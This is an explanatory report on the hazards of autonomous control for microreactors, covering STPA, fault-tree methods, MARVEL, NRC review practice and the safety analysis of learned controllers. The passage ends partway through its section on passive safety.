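# Hazard analyses of autonomous control for microreactors and other advanced reactors

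## What is an autonomous microreactor, and why remove the operators?

A microreactor is a factory-built nuclear reactor small enough to travel by truck or rail. Its likely customers are mines, military bases and remote towns, many of which now burn diesel. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have used different size limits. Ramuhalli and Cetiner (2019), in *Concepts for Autonomous Operation of Microreactors*, put the range at 1 to 20 megawatts of electricity, while Belles and Muhlheim (2018), in *Licensing Challenges Associated with Autonomous Control*, set the upper limit at 50. Microreactors are one kind of advanced reactor, a term for new designs that differ markedly from today's large water-cooled plants. According to Belles and Muhlheim, the US Army had already run eight small reactors between 1954 and 1977, one of them on a barge in the Panama Canal, but gave them up because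 of the cost and time involved.

An autonomous microreactor would run within set limits, and handle some disturbances, without a person deciding each action. US national laboratories and universities are designing control systems for this, some of which use machine learning. A smaller body of research covers hazards, which are states of the system that, in bad enough conditions, lead to a loss such as damaged fuel or a town without electricity. Some researchers search for hazards on paper with formal methods such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which examines control actions and feedback as well as broken parts. Others test a controller on a simulated reactor, although good performance there does not amount to a hazard analysis. A few have tested one on real equipment.

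### How power changes and where the heat goes

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. Engineers track this chain reaction with the multiplication factor k, the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous one. When k = 1, the reactor is critical and its power holds steady. Power rises when k is above 1 and falls when k is below 1. Reactivity, ρ = (k − 1)/k, measures how far the reactor is from critical.

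The control system changes reactivity by moving material that absorbs neutrons. Control rods slide in and out of the core. Control drums, common in microreactor designs, are cylinders around the core's edge with an absorber on one side and a neutron reflector on the other. Turning the absorber towards the core lowers the power, and turning it away raises it.

Temperature partly regulates the reactor's power without any motor. As the fuel heats up, uranium nuclei absorb more neutrons without splitting, an effect called Doppler broadening. Near a steady operating point, the change in reactivity is roughly Δρ = αΔT, where ΔT is the change in temperature and α is negative. If the customer draws more electricity, more heat leaves the core, the core cools slightly, reactivity rises, and power climbs until heat production matches heat removal again. Ramuhalli and Cetiner describe many microreactor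 concepts as slow to change and "relatively self-controlling" for this reason. They expect the autonomous system mainly to catch slow drift towards states that could affect safety if left uncorrected.

Westinghouse's eVinci design removes heat from the core with heat pipes, which need no pump to move the coolant. Each pipe is a sealed tube holding a little liquid metal. The metal boils at the hot end, the vapour condenses at the cooler end and releases its heat, and a wick draws the liquid back. The reactor is planned to produce 5 megawatts of electricity on as little as two acres and to run for eight or more years between refuellings, according to the Department of Energy's *Westinghouse eVinci Microreactor Achieves Criticality Milestone* (2026).

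Heat pipes make a microreactor mechanically simpler but harder to monitor. Most microreactor cores run above 500 °C and have little room for instruments. Ramuhalli and Cetiner expect the controller of a heat-pipe reactor to need data on failed pipes and thermal strain in the structure to determine whether enough heat is leaving the core. Core strain is a less urgent concern in reactors where coolant flows through the core.

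### Control, protection and passive safety

The control system adjusts the reactor during normal operation, for example to follow demand. The protection system is separate equipment that shuts the reactor down, or "trips" it, when a measurement reaches a safety limit. *Transformational Challenge Reactor Autonomous Control System Framework and Key Enabling Technologies* (Cetiner and Ramuhalli, 2019) works out this split for a helium-cooled demonstration reactor with a 3D-printed core that Oak Ridge was then designing. The control system would track reactor power and two core temperatures, and correct them by moving control rods or drums and changing the speed of the helium circulators. The protection system would trip the reactor on signals such as the ratio of power to helium flow, a sign of overheating.

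All the autonomous functions were in the control system. Cetiner and Ramuhalli required that the autonomous system perform no safety functions, not interfere with any, and never override an operator's command. If it failed to act in an upset, the protection system would shut the reactor down independently. Once a trip began, interlocks would keep the autonomous system from interfering until the shutdown was complete. Much of the safety case for autonomous operation depends on this arrangement, because a controller's mistakes matter less if an independent system catches them in time.

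Heat must still be removed after a trip, because radioactive material in the fuel keeps releasing it after the chain reaction stops. An active safety function, such as cooling by a motor-driven pump, needs a power supply, a signal or a person. A passive one works by natural forces such as gravity or convection, with no power supply or operator action. Engineers call a reactor inherently safe against a particular danger when its physics or materials rule that danger out, and temperature feedback is an inherent characteristic of this sort. Ramuhalli and Cetiner treat passive safety as generally part of microreactor design, but they note that some concepts also include safety systems that need active control, and passive functions can also fail.

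### The cost of people

A conventional US nuclear plant employs 500 to 1,000 people, and operators' work does not shrink in proportion to a reactor's output. *Assessment of Technoeconomic Opportunities in Automation for Nuclear Microreactors* (Naranjo de Candido, Al Rashdan and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Idaho National Laboratory, gives the ideal for a microreactor as fewer than 1.5 full-time staff per megawatt of electricity, including maintenance and security. That means at most seven people for a 5-megawatt reactor. Staffing one post around the clock takes five employees, allowing for shifts, training and leave. When Belles and Muhlheim wrote in 2018, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors, required at least two senior operators and two operators on site per shift for a single running unit. Those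 four posts take twenty employees, not counting guards or mechanics.

Naranjo de Candido and colleagues estimated the cost of four ways of staffing a site with one reactor. They assumed $178,500 a year per employee and used the sensor count from MIT's research reactor, about 250. The annual costs below include wages and the extra instruments and control hardware.

| Arrangement | Staff per reactor | Cost per year |
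|---|---|---|
| Operators, maintenance staff and armed guards on site | 22 | $3.93 million |
| The same without guards | 12 | $2.14 million |
| Operators on site; instruments replace routine equipment checks | 5 | $1.05 million |
| Nobody permanently on site; remote monitors and travelling operators | 0.10 | $0.38 million |

The last arrangement costs 82% less than the second, which served as the baseline. Only about $20,000 of its annual cost is for labour. These estimates are rough because many of the labour inputs are the researchers' own judgement, and the model leaves out repair crews, engineers, managers, trainers and the cost of any change in risk.

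Remote monitors account for half of the 0.10 employees per reactor. Naranjo de Candido and colleagues assumed that each reactor would have 24 unexpected events a year that do not lead to a shutdown, and that each event would need four hours of attention. The total is 96 hours, or about a twentieth of one employee's working year, so they assign one monitor to every 20 reactors. They add that studies of human performance would have to confirm this ratio, and that each monitor may have to cover fewer reactors if several need attention at once. If it takes five employees to staff one position around the clock, employing one monitor per 20 reactors means the person on duty would be monitoring about 100.

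They also argue against automating rare events such as upsets, shutdowns and restarts. These are hard to automate, and they take up less than 1% of operating time, so people can handle them cheaply. By contrast, Ramuhalli and Cetiner suggest that some new designs have so many possible states that developers may prepare responses only for the most likely scenarios and delegate unlikely but potentially high-consequence ones to the autonomous system. The two positions imply very different human fallbacks (in this report, what people are expected to do when the automation fails or reaches its limits). Ramuhalli and Cetiner are also motivated by speed as well as wages, since a small crew may be too slow when a reactor has to switch quickly between, say, making electricity and supplying heat.

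### Remote operation, autonomous operation and the scale between

Remote operation means monitoring or controlling the reactor from outside its site boundary. An off-site crew could command every rod movement over a data link without any autonomy, and an autonomous reactor could run next to a fully staffed control room. The cheapest arrangement in the table combines remote operation with autonomy. The reactor follows demand by itself, an off-site monitor can order a shutdown, and a licensed operator has to travel to the site to restart it. Belles and Muhlheim call control "near-autonomous" when staff are off site but can still get there, and reserve "fully autonomous" for cases such as reactors in space.

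Cetiner and Ramuhalli also distinguish autonomy from automation. An automated system carries out a predetermined action when a known condition arises, while an autonomous system selects the action itself, possibly in a situation its designers did not foresee.

Both Oak Ridge reports grade the steps in between with a scale from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. In slightly shortened form it runs:

| Level | What the computer does |
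|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; operators do it all |
| 2 | Lists the possible actions |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the operator approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the operator vetoes it within a time limit |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the operator |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the operator |
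| 10 | Acts alone and ignores the operator |

The step from level 5 to level 6 is large because at level 6 an operator who does nothing has consented rather than refused. This directly affects operator authority (a person's real ability to overrule, stop or take over from the automation) and handover (the transfer of control between person and machine). Oak Ridge's rule against overriding operator commands excludes level 10, but it does not guarantee that an operator at level 7 would learn of an action soon enough to overrule it.

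Ramuhalli and Cetiner give four reactor examples of increasing autonomy. In the first, operators do everything manually. In the second, the controller runs procedures, but a person selects each change of operating mode, such as going from standby to full power. In the third, the control system makes decisions within one mode, and the protection system overrides it at the trip limits. In the fourth, the control system also decides on some mode changes, weighing risk and ideally forecasting demand and the plant's condition. They warn that as autonomy increases, machine error becomes more likely and potentially more serious, and people may have less room to intervene. Rather than accept the existing scales, Agarwal (2023), in *Achieving a Level of Autonomy for Autonomous Operation of Microreactors*, proposes six levels closer to those for road vehicles, and argues that the NRC's guidance on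 automation levels implicitly limits what designers can attempt.

### Oak Ridge's framework for a demonstration reactor

In a cautious framework for autonomous control of the Transformational Challenge Reactor, Cetiner and Ramuhalli divided control into three layers. The bottom layer holds ordinary feedback loops, and the middle one handles changes of operating mode, such as startup. They reserved the top layer for more complex planning algorithms and left it undefined. Operators could start the reactor and bring it to full power from conventional panels with the autonomous functions switched off.

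For the middle layer, Ramuhalli and Cetiner chose a finite state machine, a model that is always in exactly one of a fixed list of states and moves between them when certain events occur. They write it as G = (X, E, f, x₀, Xₘ), where X is the set of states, E is the set of events, f gives the next state for each pairing of state and event, x₀ is the starting state, and Xₘ is the set of states that count as finishing the task. This kind of model is attractive because engineers can prove properties of it. A "non-blocking" machine can reach a finishing state from every state it can enter, so it has no dead ends or inescapable loops. "Controllability" means that no event outside the supervisor's control can move the plant into a state missing from the supervisor's model.

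Such proofs apply to the model, which may lack information about the plant's actual state. Cetiner and Ramuhalli give a textbook example with a pump, a valve that can stick, a pressure sensor and a flow sensor. While the pump is off, the sensors show no pressure and no flow, whether the valve is healthy or stuck. A valve stuck shut can be detected only when the pump starts and the sensors show pressure but no flow. A valve stuck open still looks healthy at that point.

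In their wider list of requirements, Ramuhalli and Cetiner say that engineers must be able to test the decision algorithm thoroughly and trace the reason for each decision. The algorithm must also be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same output, regardless of the algorithm's memory. Taken literally, that would rule out the finite state machine, because its response depends on its current state. They presumably want behaviour that engineers can reproduce and check.

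### The kinds of controller

Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control is widely used in industry. It computes a correction u from the error e, the gap between target and measurement: u = K₁e + K₂∫e dt + K₃ de/dt. The three terms respond to the present error, the error accumulated over time and the error's current rate of change, and engineers tune the three constants. Cetiner and Ramuhalli favoured a version without the derivative term for the demonstration reactor because the plant was simple.

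Model predictive control uses a model of the plant to forecast its behavior over the next seconds or minutes. It computes the series of actions that best meets the target without breaking set limits, applies the first action, then measures and computes again. The results depend on how closely the model matches the plant.

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, normally in a simulator, and a formula scores the results. Training adjusts the program to favour actions that score well, and often produces a neural network that turns measurements directly into commands. The result is a learned controller, meaning one whose behaviour comes at least partly from a model fitted to data or trained in simulation. A model predictive controller is also a learned controller when its plant model comes from data.

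A digital twin is a computer model of a particular plant, kept up to date with that plant's measurements. It can supply forecasts to a controller or advise operators, for instance by estimating the effect of a proposed action. An advisory twin is at about levels 2 to 4 on Sheridan's scale, because a person still takes the action.

### Where US projects stand in late 2026

Several new US reactors have reached criticality this year, at very low power. The first under the Department of Energy's pilot programme was Antares Mark-0, a microreactor with sodium heat pipes at Idaho National Laboratory, which sustained a chain reaction with essentially no measurable energy output (Patel, 2026, *Antares Mark-0 Becomes First Advanced Nuclear Reactor to Achieve Criticality*). The third, Deployable Energy's Unity, met a presidential goal of three critical reactors by 4 July (World Nuclear News, 2026, *Criticality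 for third US reactor ahead of 4 July deadline*). The Department of Energy (2026) then announced a fourth, Aalo Atomics' Aalo-X, also at zero power. Tests like these give physicists valuable data but no experience of running a reactor at power, with or without operators.

In August the Army selected the eVinci design for the next phase of a programme to power military bases, and on 3 September the design reached criticality in a test in Nevada. The Department of Energy's account of the test includes no staffing plan. Antares hopes to make its first deployments, for defence and space customers, in 2028.

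The licensing rules are also changing. The NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor regulations in September (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*), so the operator minimums of 2018 may not last. On 22 October it finalised a rule that lets commercial applicants use data from government-authorised demonstration reactors (Patel, 2026, *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*). Naranjo de Candido and colleagues assume that the first commercial units will have operators and armed guards on site day and night, and that an unstaffed fleet will come only after developers have shown the regulator that it is safe.

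## How have the laboratories looked for hazards, and have they covered learned controllers?

Before a developer can show a regulator that a reactor is safe without operators on site, someone has to identify the hazards. The US nuclear industry has long used fault trees for this. For digital equipment, US laboratories have combined fault trees with STPA, and in 2025 Idaho National Laboratory published an STPA of one command in a microreactor. A limited search found no full hazard analysis of a learned controller for a microreactor, although one may exist.

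### What a fault tree can miss

An analyst building a fault tree starts from an unwanted "top event", such as a loss of cooling, and works down through the events that could cause it. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen, while an OR gate means that any one is enough. The lowest entries, called basic events, are mostly component failures. Solving the tree gives its minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of basic events that cause the top event. If pumps A and B back each other up but share a power supply S, the minimal cut sets for a loss of cooling are {A, B} and {S}. When failures are rare and independent, the probability of the top event is roughly P(A)P(B) + P(S), so the shared power supply usually contributes the most.

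This works well for pumps and valves, but less well for a controller that does what its designers built it to do and still gives a harmful command. *Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis* (Williams and Clark, 2019) describes a digital controller that shuts a reactor down whenever the pressure passes a threshold. Operators expect and accept this pressure during startup, but the controller shuts the reactor down anyway, so the plant cannot start even though every component works. In an example from *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024), a computer disables a spacecraft's thruster while the craft is still in the air, because the computer's internal model of the situation is wrong.

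An analyst could add "controller gives the wrong command" to a fault tree as a basic event, but the method does not prompt them to, and the entry would not explain when or why the error happens. Failure modes and effects analysis has a similar gap. The analyst takes one part at a time and traces the results of its failure. Rebstock (2022), in *Hazard Analysis*, a report written at the NRC, notes that analysts cannot easily discover unplanned interactions this way. He adds that a whole system may behave unsafely as a direct result of each component behaving "safely".

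Learned controllers make this gap more important. A neural network that computes a bad command from unfamiliar measurements is still carrying out the function it learned in training, so a list of broken parts will not include the problem.

### STPA in four steps

Nancy Leveson of MIT developed STPA from the idea that safety is a control problem. Leveson writes in the *STPA Handbook* that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between components, "none of which may have failed". The analyst defines the losses and hazards to prevent, draws the control structure, looks for unsafe control actions, and then works out how each could occur.

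The following example was invented for this report and does not describe a real design or a published analysis. A controller turns the drums of a heat-pipe reactor so that the reactor's output follows the electricity demand of a remote town. Nobody is permanently on site.

In the first step the analyst lists the losses, here a release of radioactive material (L1), damage to the reactor (L2) and a town without electricity (L3). Then come the hazards. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, repeat three tests for a hazard from the handbook. It has to be a state of the whole system, it has to lead to a loss in some worst-case environment, and it has to be a state that the system never needs to enter. "A broken temperature sensor" fails the first test because it is a fault in a component. "High power" fails the third because the reactor has to run at high power to do its job.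 Two hazards that pass are:

- H1: part of the core produces more heat than the nearby heat pipes can remove (L1, L2).
- H2: the reactor produces less power than the town needs (L3).

In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of which people and devices give commands, what they control, and which measurements they get back. In this example, a remote monitor can order a shutdown. The controller sends turn commands to the drum motors, and the drums change the core's power. The controller receives temperature readings, drum positions and the town's demand. A separate protection system can trip the reactor. The controller also has a process model, which is its internal estimate of the plant's state. Here the process model is a neural network that estimates the load on every heat pipe from a dozen temperature readings, because the core has little room for instruments.

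In the third step, the analyst considers four ways each command could be unsafe. Turning the absorber towards the core lowers the power.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The controller does not turn the absorber towards the core when a heat pipe has failed and its neighbours are close to their limit | H1 |
| Given when harmful | The controller turns the absorber away from the core to meet rising demand when two neighbouring heat pipes have failed | H1 |
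| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The controller turns the absorber towards the core too late after the town's demand drops sharply | H1 |
| Too long or too short | The controller keeps turning the absorber away from the core after power has reached its target | H1 |

In the fourth step the analyst looks for loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could happen. In one scenario for the second row, the developers trained the neural network on simulations of a healthy core and of single heat-pipe failures, but not of two neighbouring pipes failing. After some years of operation, two neighbouring pipes fail in a gap between temperature sensors. The readings shift slightly, into a pattern that appeared in training only at ordinary high power, so the network estimates a comfortable margin. When the town's demand rises, the controller raises the power. The remaining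 pipes around the gap cannot carry the extra heat, and the fuel there overheats. This happens even though the control system has no faults. Its sensors are accurate, its software runs as written and its drums move as commanded.

The protection system might trip the reactor in time, and temperature feedback would resist the rise in power. The analyst still records the action, because a hazard only has to cause a loss in the worst case, and the likelihood of that loss is judged later.

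The last task is to turn the scenario into requirements. The 2020 edition of Thomas's *STPA Introduction* has a standard sentence for each type of unsafe control action. For a command given when harmful, it is that controller X "shall not provide" command Y in condition E. Here that becomes: the controller shall not turn the absorber away from the core when two neighbouring heat pipes have failed. On its own this requirement achieves little, because the controller has no way of detecting the condition. The scenario points to two better ones:

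- A temperature sensor at the cool end of every heat pipe shall feed an interlock outside the neural network, and the interlock shall block any increase in power when two neighbouring readings fall below a set value.
- The developers shall include every pair of neighbouring heat-pipe failures in the training and test simulations.

With the interlock in place, a pair of faulty sensors could block a needed increase in power and leave the town short of electricity (H2). The analyst therefore has to add the interlock to the control structure and repeat the third step for it.

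### Joining STPA to fault trees

STPA produces a long list without probabilities or ranking, while US nuclear risk assessment depends heavily on fault trees. Two laboratories have therefore combined STPA with fault trees.

Sandia National Laboratories developed Hazard and Consequence Analysis for Digital Systems (HAZCADS) in research sponsored by the Electric Power Research Institute. The analyst gathers design data, draws a control structure, identifies hazardous control actions and builds an ordinary fault tree. The analyst then adds the hazardous control actions to the tree as "undeveloped" events, whose causes the analyst has yet to study. Finally, the analyst solves the tree and sorts the cut sets by the kinds of event they contain.

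Williams and Clark tried HAZCADS on a notional main feedwater control system, which supplies water to the steam generators of a large nuclear plant. The top event was the loss of both steam generators. The ordinary fault tree had 36 cut sets, and the expanded one had 256:

| Events in the cut set | Number of cut sets |
|---|---|
| Hardware failures only | 36 |
| Hardware failures and hazardous control actions | 120 |
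| Hazardous control actions only | 100 |

The 100 cut sets in the last row lead to the loss without any hardware failure. The increase from 36 cut sets in the ordinary tree to 256 does not measure added risk, because Williams and Clark assigned no probabilities and the count depends on how many control actions the analyst adds. Eight of the system's 18 digital components appeared in no cut set, so a plant owner trying to prevent this particular loss could spend a limited cybersecurity budget on the other ten.

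The second method comes from Idaho National Laboratory and the University of Pittsburgh and concentrates on redundancy. Safety equipment often has several identical channels so that one can fail without harm, but a shared software error can disable all of them together. Engineers call this a common cause failure. An ordinary STPA control structure shows functions and leaves out duplicate channels until late in the analysis, which makes such failures easy to overlook. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2020), in *A Redundancy-Guided Approach for the Hazard Analysis of Digital Instrumentation and Control*, instead draw one layer of the control structure for each level of redundancy. Their method has seven steps:

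1. Sketch the system in detail.
2. Build a fault tree of its hardware failures.
3. Find the unsafe control actions, layer by layer.
4. Add the relevant ones to the fault tree, a step that the researchers took from HAZCADS.
5. Add common cause failures wherever components share software.
6. Solve the tree for single points of failure.
7. Look for the triggers of the worst failures and remove them.

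They write every unsafe control action to the same formula, adapted from the STPA handbook:

UCA = [source] + [type] + [control action] + [context] + [link to system hazards]

In the drum example, the source is the controller, the type is "given when harmful", the control action is turning the absorber away from the core, the context is that two neighbouring heat pipes have failed, and the link is to H1. The context matters most because the same command is usually correct.

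Shorthill and colleagues tried the method on a four-division digital reactor trip system, similar in structure to those in modern large plants. They found 196 unsafe control actions and 1,184,652 cut sets of up to six events. No cut set for the complete system had fewer than four events, largely because the plant had four different ways to trip the reactor: the automatic protection system, a separate diverse system, the main control room and a reserve shutdown room. When they analysed the automatic protection system alone, they found 13 single points of failure. All 13 were common cause failures, five in hardware and eight in software.

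That result depends partly on the researchers' assumption that all components with the same function are identical, including their software, which makes common cause failures as easy as possible to find. The result also matters for unstaffed sites, because two of the four ways to trip the reactor relied on people in control rooms. A design without a crew would have to replace those two or accept less diversity in its ways to trip the reactor.

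Idaho has since extended this work. *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* (2021) makes the redundancy-guided method part of a wider risk framework. *Systems-theoretic Hazard Analysis of Digital Human-System Interface Relevant to Reactor Trip* (2022) analyzes the digital interface between operators and the trip function, and warns that unanticipated software interactions can cause a system to fail even if no software module fails. The trials of both methods involved conventional digital equipment for large plants.

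### One command in the MARVEL microreactor

The closest published STPA of a US microreactor is *FY25 Security Inclusive Model-Based Systems Engineering Project* (Eggers, Sinha Roy and colleagues, 2025). It concerns MARVEL, a small test reactor designed for Idaho National Laboratory. Liquid sodium-potassium alloy carries heat out of the core by natural convection, and four Stirling engines turn the heat into electricity. Each engine has its own control unit, which operators can command from a control room in another building.

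The researchers combined STPA with cyber-informed engineering, in which engineers add ordinary cybersecurity and also change the physical design so that a digital fault or attack can do less harm. They wanted to do this work in a shared computer model of the reactor so that they could trace each hazard to a requirement and test the remedy.

They analysed a single command, "Engine STOP", and found six unsafe control actions:

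| Type | When "Engine STOP" is unsafe | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Coolant flow to the engine falls below 20 litres a minute | Engine damage |
| Not given | The reactor has shut down | Overcooling, thermal shock and possible release of radioactive material |
| Given | The reactor is at power | Rising reactor temperature and a trip |
| Too early | The reactor has not yet come down to the specified power | Rising reactor temperature and a trip |
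| Too late | Coolant flow has already fallen below 20 litres a minute | Engine damage |
| Too late | The reactor has already shut down | Overcooling, thermal shock and possible release of radioactive material |

Overcooling is the most serious of these hazards and perhaps the least obvious. An engine with no failed parts can cause it by running on after a trip, because it keeps removing heat from a reactor that now produces much less. The metal around the coolant then cools too fast and may crack.

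Eggers and colleagues traced three of the six unsafe control actions to possible causes. They described 16 scenarios that could make the engine run without coolant, 14 that could keep it running after a trip and 15 that could stop it while the reactor is at power. They grouped the scenarios by location, such as the control unit, its feedback or the path that carries its commands, and gave accidental and deliberate examples where they applied. For example, a flow sensor can send the wrong voltage because it has worn out or there is air in the loop. A wiring fault or a cyberattack can make a stop command disappear. A person can leave the engine's local panel set to "Local" and press its start/stop button, which gives the engine conflicting commands.

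Many of the proposed remedies are simple. One is a second flow switch wired directly to the engine, so it works even if the control unit fails, though the researchers point out that the switch adds a failure mode of its own. Another is a separate circuit that lets operators stop the engines manually. In 2025 the MARVEL team also redesigned the heat-extraction system, adding an intermediate cooling loop and moving the engines out of the reactor pit. Eggers and colleagues cite the overcooling event and engine reliability as reasons for the change.

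The study has three main limits for autonomous operation. First, it covers only one command to the engines and leaves out the control drums and central rod, which the researchers plan to include later. Second, they did not test their remedies in the computer model. Their first software tool, Innoslate, could not exchange system models with the simulation program Simulink, so they moved to another set of tools and left the comparison of designs for future work. Third, the analysis includes no learned component. The simulated control unit uses PID control for its pumps and a similar scheme for its fan, and operators start and stop the engines. One recurring remedy, regular operator rounds to inspect the equipment, would also be hard to keep at a site with no permanent staff.

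### The NRC on judging a hazard analysis

The NRC needs a way to judge any hazard analysis that a developer presents as part of its case for a licence. In work on this published in 2021 and 2022, the agency viewed STPA favourably but acknowledged that it had little experience with the method.

*Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) describes how 59 NRC staff were introduced to the method through six seminars, four workshops and a discussion forum. In the exercises, staff received descriptions of real nuclear control systems but were not told that each contained a flaw that had already led to one or more events. Every group found real flaws that the original design teams, using traditional methods, had missed or considered only superficially. Teams of about four or more people were the most consistent.

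These results are encouraging, but they come from favourable conditions. John Thomas, the lead investigator, is a co-author of the STPA handbook, and the groups had access to an expert facilitator. Every system in the workshops had a known flaw, so the exercises could not show how often STPA produces false alarms, or how often a team finds one flaw and overlooks another. No control group used fault trees on the same systems with the same amount of help.

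The NRC participants were most concerned about applications that rely heavily on STPA. An applicant might, for example, use the same design in all its redundant channels and argue that this is acceptable because STPA has identified every significant hazard. According to Thomas and colleagues, the NRC had no experience of using STPA effectively on such a case, no guidance for reviewing it and no criteria for judging whether the analysts were competent. It was also unclear what other evidence the agency should require. Staff recommended gaining practice on a real project before writing the guidance.

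Rebstock describes hazard analysis as qualitative and partly subjective. A reviewer can show that a statement in the analysis is wrong, but can hardly prove that nothing is missing. Rebstock therefore puts great weight on the analysts' training, their knowledge of the design and their independence from its designers, and he says that reviewers need training as well.

He also argues that hazard analysis may be the only available way to gain adequate assurance about digital systems "of more than trivial complexity". If he is right, the NRC may have to depend on a method that nobody can prove is complete. That is a good reason to keep an independent protection system even when the controller's hazard analysis looks thorough.

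In 2022 Rebstock found very little published guidance on reviewing hazard analyses apart from RIL-1101, a 2015 NRC research document that includes a checklist for recognising hazards. He considered RIL-1101 an adequate starting point and recommended that the NRC write guidance for the types of analysis it was most likely to receive. By then STPA and related methods were becoming dominant for complex digital systems. His report does not bind the NRC or applicants.

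### Learned controllers

Several studies cover part of what a hazard analysis of a learned microreactor controller would need. In 2020, Sandia proposed applying STPA to microreactor automation. Other researchers have scored the risks of remote operation by multiplying likelihood by consequence, or have applied STPA to handover. Outside the nuclear industry, researchers have applied STPA to many systems with learned components.

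*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a British survey, covers 31 papers of this kind. Autonomous road vehicles are the most common subject. Others include ships and robots, but none listed is a reactor. Only two of the 31 papers include the development of the learned model in the control structure. The others analyse the system in operation, after data collection and training are finished.

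This omission would matter in the drum example. An analyst who looks only at the running reactor can find that the neural network's estimate might be wrong, but would miss the underlying cause, which is the developers' choice of training simulations. Qi and colleagues therefore add data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment to the control structure. This makes the developers controllers too, so leaving neighbouring heat-pipe failures out of the training data becomes an unsafe control action with its own causes and requirements. They also divide the learned model into its layers to locate errors more precisely. They demonstrate the method on automatic emergency braking in cars.

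Senczyszyn and colleagues, funded by the US Army, study controllers trained by reinforcement learning. They object that ordinary STPA requires the analyst to examine individual control actions and the logic behind them. In a neural network that logic is spread over thousands or millions of numbers, and checking every combination of state and action would take far too much computation. They instead divide the task into phases, test the trained controller in each phase under increasingly severe disturbances, and use the failures to set operating limits or change the training.

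They tried this on a simulated delivery drone flying around a tree. The drone succeeded in every flight with no wind or a light breeze, in 95% of flights at a wind speed of 4.5 metres per second, in 55% at 9 and in 40% at 18. They conclude that the controller is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training conditions, with wind up to 4.5 metres per second.

A reactor developer could not accept that conclusion on similar evidence. The baseline test had 20 flights, so a 95% success rate means one failure. Even 20 successes in a row would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of almost 14%. On some of its successful flights, the drone also flew closer to the tree than its safety constraint allowed. Senczyszyn and colleagues do not report results for the retrained controller, and they say their method cannot guarantee finding every loss scenario. The method is partly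 a formal hazard analysis and partly a simulation test, because it finds those scenarios by experiment and not from the control structure.

Another approach places a separate safety check around the learned controller. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) applies STPA to a neural-network controller with such a check. The paper's definition of an unsafe control action covers feedback as well as commands, so the analysis directly includes missing or late measurements.

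The nearest work found from a US nuclear laboratory is an appendix to *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The main report includes trials of GPT-4 as an aid to STPA, in which the AI assists the analyst and controls nothing. The appendix is more relevant, because it deals with control systems that depend on a learned model. It describes a way to estimate, for each prediction, whether the training data support it:

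r(x′) = Q × (1/N) Σ K(x′, xᵢ)

x′ is the new case, made up of the current measurements and the model's prediction from them. Q is the model's accuracy on its training data, and the sum runs over N nearby training cases xᵢ. K measures similarity, and equals 1 when the new case matches a training case exactly and falls towards 0 as they differ more. The developers set how fast it falls for each measurement. If r is below a chosen threshold, the control system rejects the prediction and switches to a method that does not depend on learned data. Shorthill and colleagues demonstrate this on a digital twin for simulated losses of coolant flow in Experimental Breeder Reactor II, but do not work out how to choose the threshold for a given application.

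This is a reliability check, not a hazard analysis. It can flag a prediction with little support in the training data, but it does not identify which commands would be dangerous or what should happen after the switch. It also depends on unfamiliar plant states producing unfamiliar measurements. In the drum example, the two failed heat pipes produced readings that looked like ordinary high power, so the prediction could receive a high score and the controller would still raise the power.

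## Can a wrong control action do harm in a passively safe reactor?

If the controller in the drum example raises the power after two heat pipes have failed, it does not necessarily cause an accident. Most proposals for autonomous microreactors depend on the claim that the reactor's physics will limit the effects of a controller's mistakes, so that they reduce output but not safety. Published analyses support this claim for many mistakes, provided that mechanical stops limit the drums' movement and an independent system can shut the reactor down. They do not show that the physics will prevent damage to components, or that losing output is harmless at a site with no other source of power.

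### The argument from passive safety

The argument starts from the small amount of radioactive material in the core. Fission products build up roughly in proportion to the energy a reactor has released. *MARVEL Hazard Evaluation* (Patterson, 2023) assumes that MARVEL, which produces 85 kilowatts of heat, has run continuously for two years at about 111 kilowatts. Over the same period, a large plant producing 3,000 megawatts of heat would build up about 27,000 times as much as this assumed core. MARVEL is small even for a microreactor, and one producing 5 megawatts of heat would build up about 45 times as much.

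A small core also needs little cooling after a shutdown. Radioactive decay at first produces 6% to 7% of the reactor's earlier power. For MARVEL, that is about 6 kilowatts, the output of a few domestic heaters. Patterson expects that even if the engines remove none of this heat, it will spread through the reactor's structures and shielding into the surrounding air, and the fuel will stay below its operating limits.

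The last part of the argument is temperature feedback. If a controller wrongly adds reactivity ρ₀, the core heats up until the feedback cancels it. At that point ρ₀ + αΔT = 0, where α is the negative temperature coefficient of reactivity, so the temperature rise is roughly ΔT = ρ₀/|α|. With an illustrative α of −0.00002 per degree Celsius, adding 0.001 of reactivity warms the core by 50 degrees, while adding 0.01 warms it by 500. The power stabilises in both cases, but the larger rise may damage the fuel. Feedback therefore protects the core only if something else limits how much reactivity the controller can add.

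If all three parts hold, safety depends little on people or automation. *Human Factors Considerations for Automating Microreactors* (Fleming, Nyre-Yu and Luxat, 2020), a Sandia report for the NRC, suggests that the tasks of people and automation might then be only a secondary check. *Risk-Informed Opportunities and Challenges for Microreactors* (2023), an Oak Ridge conference paper, describes the reactors as "highly automated, and inherently safe" and considers placing them in or very near towns.

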